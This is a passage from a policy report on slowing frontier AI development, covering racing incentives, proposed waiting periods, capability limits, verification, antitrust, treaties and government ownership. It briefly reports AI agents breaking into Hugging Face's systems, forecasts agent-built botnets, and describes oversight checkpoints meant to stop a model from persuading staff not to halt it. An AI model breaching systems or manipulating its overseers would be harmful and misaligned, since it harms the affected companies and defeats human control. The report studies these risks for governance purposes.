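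Verification can help even without fines if the companies face the same choice every quarter. Suppose each company slows down as long as the other does, and returns to racing for good once it discovers cheating. If inspectors uncover the cheating within a quarter, a company that cheats gains $2 billion once and then gives up $6 billion in every later quarter. If the cheating stays hidden for a year, the company gains $8 billion, but it is still worse off within two quarters of being caught. Cheating then makes sense only for a company that expects a year's head start to be decisive, which is a realistic worry if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

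#### Where the table misleads

The example assumes that both companies believe the danger is real. A company that thought accidents were impossible would expect $10 billion whether both companies raced or both slowed down, so it would have no reason to sign an agreement.

On these numbers, nobody would slow down alone, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026. One explanation is that slowing down has rewards that the table leaves out. Dario Amodei, in an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If slowing down alone brought in staff and customers worth more than $3 billion, it would be the better choice even against a rival that raced. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic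 is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race too.

Real companies also differ in size and in how far along they are. A company with a year's lead can slow down and stay ahead, whereas one that is three months behind may see a rival's pause as its best chance to catch up. Each additional developer makes agreement harder, since any one that stays out can take customers from all the rest. The table also includes only the companies' own losses, not harm to others, such as patients at a hospital that loses its computer systems. The pace that suits the companies best may therefore still be too fast for everyone else.

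### The employees' letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that the number soon reached 1,224 and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text.

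In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), the signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". According to Fortune (2026), they also wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

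The letter probably has wide support because its request is modest. Someone who wants a slowdown now and someone who hopes never to need one can both agree that the option should exist. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders take rapid automation seriously, but not that 1,224 of them want to slow down. Mowshowitz takes it to show that many employees are terrified, which goes further than the text does.

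### Amodei's two essays

Amodei went further than the letter in his September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*. He thought that if researchers had an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

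Amodei's view on pacing AI development hardened after AI systems began to help build their successors and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could set up lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, though his own company had similar, less serious incidents.

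Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, possibly on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself. Amodei compared this limit to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles during the Cold War, and thought it barely achievable. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which lets outsiders watch the company but does not slow it down.

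In a second essay, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down a little by delaying pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to give the company time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work, on top of dozens already transferred, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that these will make up for part of the delay.

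Amodei also set out five principles for a federal law on developers at or near the frontier:

- They would assess risks when they start to train a model and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release, and would publish serious incidents.
- Outside tests and audits would be compulsory, and officials could block a dangerous model's training and internal use as well as its release.
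- Developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- After a large jump in capability, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Safety and security standards would rise with a model's capability, and officials could halt training or use of a model that failed them.

States could set stricter rules in most areas, and companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm caused by carelessness.

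#### What a waiting period would do

The waiting period is the newest of these ideas. Amodei wants it to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better successors without human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that he compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

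A 90-day wait would usually delay the next model by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep working with the old one. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast, then

*delay = length of wait × (1 − 1/k)*

as long as the wait ends before the work does. In the invented figures below, the next model would take 180 days with the old model's help.

| Invented speed-up from the new model | Time to the next model without a wait | Time with a 90-day wait | Delay |
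|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 164 days | 172 days | 8 days |
| 2 times | 90 days | 135 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 99 days | 81 days |

The rule would slow developers only a little while AI gives researchers modest help, but a great deal if research began to accelerate uncontrollably. This makes it easier to accept than a fixed yearly limit on progress. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version on itself, which would delay the next model by only a week if the new one doubled the speed of research.

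However, the wait would not limit progress from larger computers or better human ideas. People would also have to use the time well. Two or three months might be enough to discover that a model cheats, but not to find out why.

Amodei still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support one if every relevant country joined. He also objects that Amodei does not explain why he trusts Anthropic to recognise when it could no longer build AI safely. An outside agency able to extend the wait would partly answer this objection.

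### OpenAI's limits on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, hours after Amodei's second essay. It calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, even if researchers learn to align it perfectly, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. To pass the first, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

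A threshold needs a number. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, used alongside other tests. An examiner gives the model a passage and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each actual next token. For *N* tokens,

*log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p*

A perfect predictor would score 0. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, a score of 0.69 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

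OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores eight days before the memo, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Strong skills in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared in models scoring below 0.8. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that a model at about 0.76 began to settle long-standing mathematical questions one after another, and that Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

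Perplexity would reflect gains from more efficient use of computers, which a limit on computing power would miss. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says these gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration.

The measure also has large gaps, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki lists several of them. Developers use different test data, and a score does not translate directly into skill at particular tasks. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stay at the limit and keep improving its models through reinforcement learning.

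OpenAI's limit would stay in place until someone had learned to monitor the model, whereas Amodei's wait would expire regardless unless an agency extended it. OpenAI's limit could therefore hold development back for years if the research went badly. That offers more protection, but it also gives companies a stronger motive to cheat or to argue that they have met the test. The memo leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

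### The replies of Meta and the White House

Three days after Amodei's first essay, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's decision shows that a company can act alone when it sees a problem, but not that it would do so in a close race. The decision is also in tension with his warning that a month's delay could lose the United States its lead. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Meta's plan covers cooperation between developers and the US government but not cooperation with other countries.

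President Trump has been at least as unenthusiastic about slowing development. AP's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reported his vow on the day he signed the White House accord, and Jay Clayton, who heads his Super Intelligence Force, opposes a pause. Waiting briefly before using a new model in research is a much smaller step than a pause, so the administration could accept it without contradicting itself, but it has shown little sign of wanting to.

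### Checking that a slowdown is real

An inspector enforcing Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would need to know when training finished and what the model did during the wait. The inspector could check access logs to see whether staff used the model for research, but would find it harder to establish the purpose of that research. The purpose matters if the rule exempts work on safety and security, as Anthropic's 14-day trial does. Some work may also serve more than one purpose. Using a new model to repair a faulty training environment, for example, may make the next model both safer and more capable.

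Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot verify even Anthropic's six-week delay, because nobody outside the company had seen the original November date. It accepts that the schedule changed in some way. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, also mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. METR's staff at Anthropic are better placed to check, if they can see planning documents and computer logs as well as finished models.

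Large training runs leave physical traces. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that developers notify the government before such a run and that auditors of the largest data centres receive anonymous reports of chip use. In one method, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be in use for an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the calculation, which protects trade secrets. As a result, however, the auditor cannot tell whether a declared customer service is really a research project. The method would also miss many small experiments that together improve the next model.

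A capability limit requires testing every developer's models in the same way. OpenAI calculates its perplexity scores on its own internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. An independent examiner could keep a secret set of documents and run every company's models on it. Since models divide text into tokens differently, the examiner would also have to convert the scores to a common unit, such as uncertainty per character.

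Even with good measurements, nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without the agreement. Progress might slow because research had become difficult, or speed up even though companies were holding back. Checking whether companies kept to specific dates and thresholds is easier than measuring how much time this gained.

### Why antitrust law gets in the way

Companies that settle these rules among themselves risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to rivals who agree to limit what they produce. AI developers compete largely by improving their models, so an agreement to improve them more slowly directly restrains competition. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified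 pause that Anthropic had raised in June.

An agreement among companies to slow development may violate US antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A court might be more lenient toward a brief pause in response to a proven danger, but companies that misjudge the law can owe three times the damage they caused.

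*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier plan by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pause some of its work and notify the other developers, who then pause as well. The antitrust risk probably depends on how the pause is arranged. It is fairly low if each company decides for itself under public pressure, and higher if the companies agree in advance to stop together or hire one auditor whose findings bind them all. If a law requires the pause, the companies need no agreement.

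Antitrust risk is a strong practical reason to set the pace of development by statute. Amodei has also asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that companies can begin talks sooner. A promise by the Justice Department not to sue would help only in part, because state attorneys general and private companies could still sue. Lawfare has published proposals for clearer rules and safe harbours for safety cooperation, and Congress could pass a safe harbour that bound state attorneys general and private companies as well. A narrow version might cover talks about test results and the timing of training runs, with an official present, but not talks about prices or customers.

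### Agreement across borders

A wait that applied only in the United States would give foreign developers time to catch up. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the invented example above, delaying each new model by 45 days would use up a six-month lead after four generations if Chinese developers continued at full speed. Amodei would offset this by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and by making it harder to steal models or to copy them by training on their answers.

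The United States and China have at least begun to talk. On September 25, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). A quick warning from one country to the other could help contain runaway agents like those of July, but it would not limit what either country builds.

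The Paris call for AI safety and security, announced in November, is broader but has no more force. BetaKit lists Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands among its supporters, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The companies promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. These commitments would be useful in an emergency, but they don't slow development. The American and Chinese governments did not join, nor did Google and Meta, and the text leaves enforcement unclear. A British proposal for a global pact would have the same weakness unless the United States and China joined it.

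#### Belfield's two treaty bodies

Belfield borrows from the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with peaceful nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites.

The proposed International AI Agency would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. It would harmonise national rules, check whether countries enforce them and eventually inspect data centres. It would also help members share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. A Secure Chips Agreement would press countries to comply, because only those whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips. Officials would first register each chip under a unique number, then add random audits to detect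 smuggling, and later build controls into the chips.

The plan relies on a bottleneck in the supply of AI chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making them have only one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas the nuclear items under export control each have between 6 and 59. He also assumes that better models will continue to need far more computing power. If new methods let a developer train a frontier model on a modest number of ordinary chips, or spread the work over many small sites, the agency would lose much of its control over training. It would also struggle with finished models because, unlike enriched uranium, a model can be copied by anyone who has its weights.

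Whether China would accept inspectors is harder to predict. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), says that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, but that rival powers may share an interest in safe systems. Belfield's treaty offers chips as a reward for accepting oversight, but Amodei wants to keep those chips from China to protect the American lead. If the United States withheld them regardless of what China did, the treaty would lose its main incentive, and China would have more reason to build its own supply.

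Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades, far longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning. Governments could start the chip registry soonest, because the United States and its allies could number the chips they make without waiting for China. American officials could also use its records to verify a slowdown at home.

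## Government ownership and direction of frontier AI

A government that owned or directed the leading developers could order them to slow down, instead of having to persuade rivals to make and keep an agreement. Proposals range from a small non-voting shareholding to a single state project that replaces private frontier development.

### Five forms of ownership and direction

In full nationalisation, the state takes over ownership and control of a company. Soft nationalisation leaves the shares in private hands while officials gradually gain influence through laws, contracts and other tools. With a minority public stake, the government becomes one shareholder among many. In a public-private partnership, the state and companies fund a project together and divide the work by contract. A single government-run project brings all of a country's frontier AI development under state command.

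Full nationalisation is different from a single project, though people often confuse the two. A state could buy three developers and let them keep competing. It could also run a single project without buying any company, by hiring developers as contractors and reserving the best chips for the project.

| Arrangement | Who owns the model | Who gives the orders | Who bears the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
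| Full nationalisation | State | Officials, or managers they appoint | Taxpayers, and former owners if the state underpays them |
| Soft nationalisation | Company | Managers, within limits that officials set | Shareholders, unless public money covers them |
| Minority public stake | Company, which the state partly owns | Managers and the board; the state only if its shares carry votes or a veto | All shareholders, including the state |
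| Public-private partnership | Whoever the contract names | A joint body or the lead government | Partners, as the contract provides |
| Single government-run project | State, perhaps with rights for contractors | Officials | Mostly taxpayers |

Full nationalisation would be expensive even if it covered only the frontier developers. The Business Times' *Who should own AI?*, a reply to two economists who want to nationalise parts of the industry, accepts that their argument is strongest for frontier developers and much weaker for chip factories and app makers. But investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* puts Anthropic at close to $1 trillion. Buying both at those valuations would cost about $1.8 trillion.

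In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to seize frontier AI companies without bailing out their owners. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for private property it takes, so the owners would have a strong case in court.

### Two forecasts from 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. His chapter *IV. The Project*, in Situational Awareness, claims that no start-up can handle superintelligence. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports that he also expected key research secrets to leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

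Aschenbrenner did not think money would prevent this. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took 0.4% of American GDP at their peaks, or about $100 billion a year today, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis.

Readers disagree about what Aschenbrenner predicted. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, thinks he expected the state to absorb the companies. Buteau, in *Situational Awareness is the AI acceleration thesis in one place*, thinks he did not necessarily mean literal nationalisation.

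Later in 2024 another group of researchers replied that a takeover was unlikely, and coined the term "soft nationalisation" for what they expected instead. They argued that the companies were too large to buy, that their AI teams were too closely tied to the rest of the business, and that American officials believed private competition had put the country ahead. The researchers predicted that the government would use one policy tool after another as its security worries grew, and take ownership only as a last resort.

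Events so far fit the reply better. By early December 2026 the government had not announced a project of the kind Aschenbrenner described, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies. Sam Altman said in March that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but he thought this unlikely on the current course, Futurism reported. Aschenbrenner was right that the security agencies would become involved, since the NSA now helps decide which models the government tests. His deadline is still a year or two away. His warning about leaks is harder to judge, because successful spies would keep their thefts secret.

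### The tools of soft nationalisation

The researchers sorted the government's tools into 13 groups, most of which contain measures ranging from mild to severe. To influence a company's management, for example, officials could begin with an advisory role, then demand seats on the board, and finally choose the executives. To control computing power, they could begin by asking companies to report their chips and end by owning the data centres.

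The effects of these tools add up because each takes a different decision away from a company's managers. A developer might need permission to start a training run, be allowed to hire only researchers with security clearance and sell only to approved customers, and have to fill military orders first. Officials would then largely decide what it builds and for whom, even though its shareholders still owned the whole company.

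One reader of the 2024 proposal objected that most industries are heavily regulated but are not called nationalised. The same objection applies to Kalash (2026). *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* counts subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts as signs that nationalisation has already begun. By that standard, most arms makers would also count as nationalised. The term is more useful for officials choosing what a company builds than for ordinary testing and inspection.

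**Procurement.** A government can attach conditions to what it buys, and its threat to stop buying carries more weight the more it buys. In June 2026 the White House told national security agencies to adopt commercial AI models faster, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. The Department of War had already used its position as a customer in February, when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. The government wanted fewer restrictions than the developer did in that dispute, so more state direction does not always lead to more caution.

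The Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market in June. Its letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the action came close to another tool on the researchers' list, control over who may work on a model. The administration also delayed the worldwide release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company* (2026).

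**Emergency production powers.** The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. President Biden used it in a 2023 order to make developers report large training runs and safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act also lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) thinks the government might use this power to buy up so much computing capacity that nobody else could train a frontier model. No president has tried this, and she adds that lawyers dispute whether the government could do it without approval from Congress or the courts.

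**Security rules.** A widely used scale from the research organisation RAND has five levels of protection for model weights. The top two are meant to stop hostile states. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 had reached the third level, which should defeat criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Reaching the top level would mean vetting employees' finances and private lives, restricting their travel, and making them work in windowless rooms without their phones. A company that did this alone would lose staff to its rivals, and might break discrimination law if it turned away foreigners without a government order. A government could therefore improve security a good deal by imposing the same rules on every developer, without owning any of them.

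Officials could also direct how companies use their computing power. Developers have pledged $2.4 billion of computing power to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to scientific research. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) calls for a second White House accord, under which each developer would use at least 75% of its computing power to serve users. It cites an estimate that the current share is below 40%.

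That would leave less computing power for building AI that improves itself, which could reduce the danger of losing control. It would not address misuse by customers, and might give them more computing power for it. The proposal also relies on evaluators inside every company to check compliance, but the September accord requires only an external auditor or evaluator.

### Public stakes and the three risks

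Altman first offered the Trump administration shares in OpenAI in 2025. The company would donate between 1% and 5% of its equity to a public fund, so taxpayers would pay nothing, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. He also wanted the other leading American developers to give 5%, according to a July 2026 Financial Times report cited in Moon's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. His model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend.

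The plan would probably need congressional approval, according to Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*. The parties had announced no final terms by early December. When TIME asked Trump in the autumn about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He pointed to the government's purchase of about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which did not include a board seat.

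*'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Trump wants a stake in order to make Americans rich. At OpenAI's March valuation, 5% of the company was worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American.

If the public fund owned this 5% without votes, it would share the profits but could do nothing directly about any of the three risks. If OpenAI's agents again broke into another company's systems, the fund would have no right to see the internal alerts and could not order anyone to stop the run. It also could not make a model refuse to help a hacker or a bioterrorist.

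The stake could even make the government a worse regulator. If blocking a release for a month cut OpenAI's value by a hypothetical 2%, or about $17 billion, a 5% stake would lose about $850 million. That is a small sum for a federal government, but it may matter to politicians who have promised dividends to voters.

Senator Sanders wants the government to own 50% of the leading AI companies, with voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions. Public directors could then hold back a dangerous model. They would also be protecting a holding ten times as large, which would lose $8.5 billion in the same example.

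Kalash would manage this conflict by placing the shares in a separate fund that the ministries regulating or buying AI could not control. The fund would have limited voting rights or none, and the company would get no exemption from competition, liability or safety law. These are sensible protections against favouritism and political meddling, but they work by making the owner passive, so the fund could not use its shares to improve safety either.

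A golden share, a special share that carries a veto over certain decisions, is more promising. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for golden shares that governments could use when public safety is threatened. The Trump administration obtained one in US Steel in 2025, when it let a Japanese company buy the steelmaker. If the share pays no dividend, the state has no financial reason to avoid using its veto. However, the share binds only the company that issues it, and someone still has to define a threat to public safety. A blocking law could set that definition for every developer at once.

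A public owner also has to consider what happens if the company fails. Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2026. If the shares were a gift, the public could lose no more than their value, but the government might feel pressure to rescue a company in which it had given every citizen a stake. Kalash wants the terms to rule out an automatic rescue. He also wants companies that receive public support to deposit their safety documents with a third party, so that the knowledge is not lost in a bankruptcy.

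Companies can share profits with the public without giving the government a stake. Anthropic, which was not in talks about a government stake in July, said in October that it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund owned by the company. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the fund could receive another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. The plan still needed shareholders' approval, and it would give the public no say over Anthropic's models.

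### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and Western AI companies train frontier models together. His closest comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs of an American-led project and receive different levels of access. He notes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. He would leave China out because of the technology's military value and the danger of theft.

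He ranks this partnership against a company-led project and a project run by one state on seven qualities, with 1 as the best rank.

| Quality | What Belfield means by it | Company | One state | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People accept the process as fair, and many share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Thieves and spies cannot take the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody deploys the model until tests show it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
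| Non-adversarial | Rivals do not race and cut corners | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | Other states do not feel threatened enough to start a conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Those who run the project do not abuse its power | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | The project could really happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks add up to 10 for the allies and 16 for each of the others, but the total proves little because it weights every quality equally and doesn't show how far apart the options are on each one. Feasibility also differs from the other qualities because a project that never starts has none of the other benefits. The ranks are Belfield's own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

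The partnership's high rank for safety depends partly on allies restraining the United States, but Belfield expects the American government to make the final decisions after consulting them. An ally could object or threaten to leave. The Netherlands or Taiwan could influence decisions this way because their companies are essential to making advanced chips. An ally that mainly contributed money would have less influence.

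Belfield would build the partnership in five steps:

1. The members agree on a pilot project and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips.
2. They build a shared data centre and train one frontier model under strict security.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they expand it with each new generation of chips.
4. They bring in the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by having chipmakers sell their best chips only to the partnership.
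5. They negotiate monitoring agreements with rival states.

The fourth step is the most drastic because it would end independent frontier development in the member countries. Companies would have to choose to join, and Belfield expected rising costs to persuade them. He thought a single training run might cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and the computers for it about ten times as much. So far, investors have been willing to pay. Anthropic alone raised $65 billion in a recent funding round, so the leading companies need government money less than the plan assumes.

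Other proposals would include allies more loosely. Altman supports an American-led forum that would set standards and share the technology with countries that follow them. Forethought, a research organisation, has explored a coalition modelled on Intelsat, which began as an international consortium for communications satellites. The coalition would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon.

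### Safety inside a single government project

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts on AI safety and governance to find out how a government could make a centralised AGI project safer. She takes no position on whether a government should start one.

Centralising frontier AI development in a single project makes it easier to pause. A company that pauses may lose customers to a rival, but a project with no domestic competitors could set one list of limits and keep to it.

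In her design, Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to stop the project's largest models from advancing. Engineers would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough, at several checkpoints:

- before pretraining;
- after pretraining, before the further training that refines the model's behaviour;
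- before staff use the model for their own research;
- before anyone gives it access to more systems, data or computing power.

Each step would need a supermajority of the board. These checks would cover the internal work that led to the Hugging Face breach, which a test at release would not.

Any engineer who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could also halt a training run at once. The request would go to one designated person, who would have no contact with the model while on duty, so that the model could not talk them out of halting the run. The engineer would have about an hour to justify the halt in writing, and more senior people would have to approve a longer halt. This would help only if somebody wanted to stop, and the OpenAI staff who looked into June's alert did not want to.

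Auditors would look for safeguards that only seemed to work. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Keeping that team apart from the people managing the risks would make it harder for them to skew the estimates. A national laboratory would develop ways to verify an international slowdown, in case the project found that it could not build AGI safely.

However, Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. If the board followed its own rules, it would probably have to pause the project, perhaps for years. A government that had started the project to beat China would find this very hard. Centralisation would remove the race between American companies but could intensify the race between countries.

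A government AI project would also put great power in a few hands, and its overseers would belong to the government they were overseeing. CAISI's recent history shows the risk, since the White House stopped it from publishing and pushed out a director within days. Hastings-Woodhouse would model appointments on an existing nuclear safety board, whose five members need Senate confirmation and can include no more than three from any one party. This would give overseers more protection than CAISI has, but a president could still leave seats empty, and many of the best-qualified experts might already work for the project.

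### One project or several

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) compare a single Western project with several. They describe the paper as a rough research note.

Supporters of centralisation expect a single project to end the race between Western developers. Hadshar and Davidson think the effect may be smaller than they expect, because teams inside the project could still compete and a government can restrain a race between companies by regulating them. Competition also has some safety benefits, such as giving companies a reason to examine one another's systems.

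Centralising American AI development could ease or intensify the race with China. If it made development faster, the larger lead might give the project more time for safety work or push China to speed up. Bureaucracy could also slow the project and shrink its lead.

Security is a better argument for one project, since spies would have fewer places to attack. If each of *n* projects has the same independent chance *p* of losing its model to thieves in a year, then

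*chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| Invented example | Yearly chance of theft from each project | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies with their own security | 10% | 34% |
| Four companies with government-standard security | 5% | 19% |
| One project with government-standard security | 5% | 5% |

About half of the improvement comes from better security, which the government could require without merging the companies. The estimate in the last row is probably too optimistic, though. Foreign spies would turn all their attention to the one remaining target, and a huge national project might employ as many potential leakers as the four companies did. If the chance of theft from the single project rose to 19%, merging the companies would have gained nothing.

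If one uncontrolled model is enough to cause a disaster, the risk of losing control also grows with the number of projects, because each one is another chance for a serious mistake. But a single project would have one management and one view of which safety methods work, and there would be no other frontier developer to notice if that view was wrong.

Having rival developers has already been useful in a small way. In June, Anthropic tested its competitors' models to show that the Fable 5 jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. With only one project, nobody could have made that comparison, and customers and officials would have no better-run developer to turn to.

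In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear which arrangement is better overall. They tentatively guess that centralising would be worse, because it would concentrate too much power. They would rather researchers worked on making either arrangement safer than on making a single project more likely.

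## The case for government control

Supporters of government control make four main arguments: developers would bear only part of the losses from a catastrophe, states have means that companies lack, a few executives should not decide whether to endanger everyone, and governments already control nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. All four depend on the premise that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and so far the evidence for this is stronger for cyberattacks than for bioterrorism. The arguments also justify different degrees of control, and most justify far less than government ownership.

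### Harm that developers could not pay for

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Applied to frontier AI, the argument runs:

1. A developer takes more care when it expects to pay for the harm it causes.
2. The owners of a company cannot lose more than the company is worth.
3. The worst AI catastrophes could cost far more than any developer is worth.
4. Developers will therefore take too little care against those catastrophes unless someone makes them take more.

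The economist Steven Shavell analysed the second premise in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". In this invented example, a developer is worth $500 billion. Slower and more careful testing would cost it $10 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The testing is worth

*fall in the yearly chance × loss if the catastrophe happens*

For society, the loss is the whole harm. For the company's owners, it stops at $500 billion.

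| Invented cost of the catastrophe | Yearly value of the testing to society | Yearly value to the owners |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
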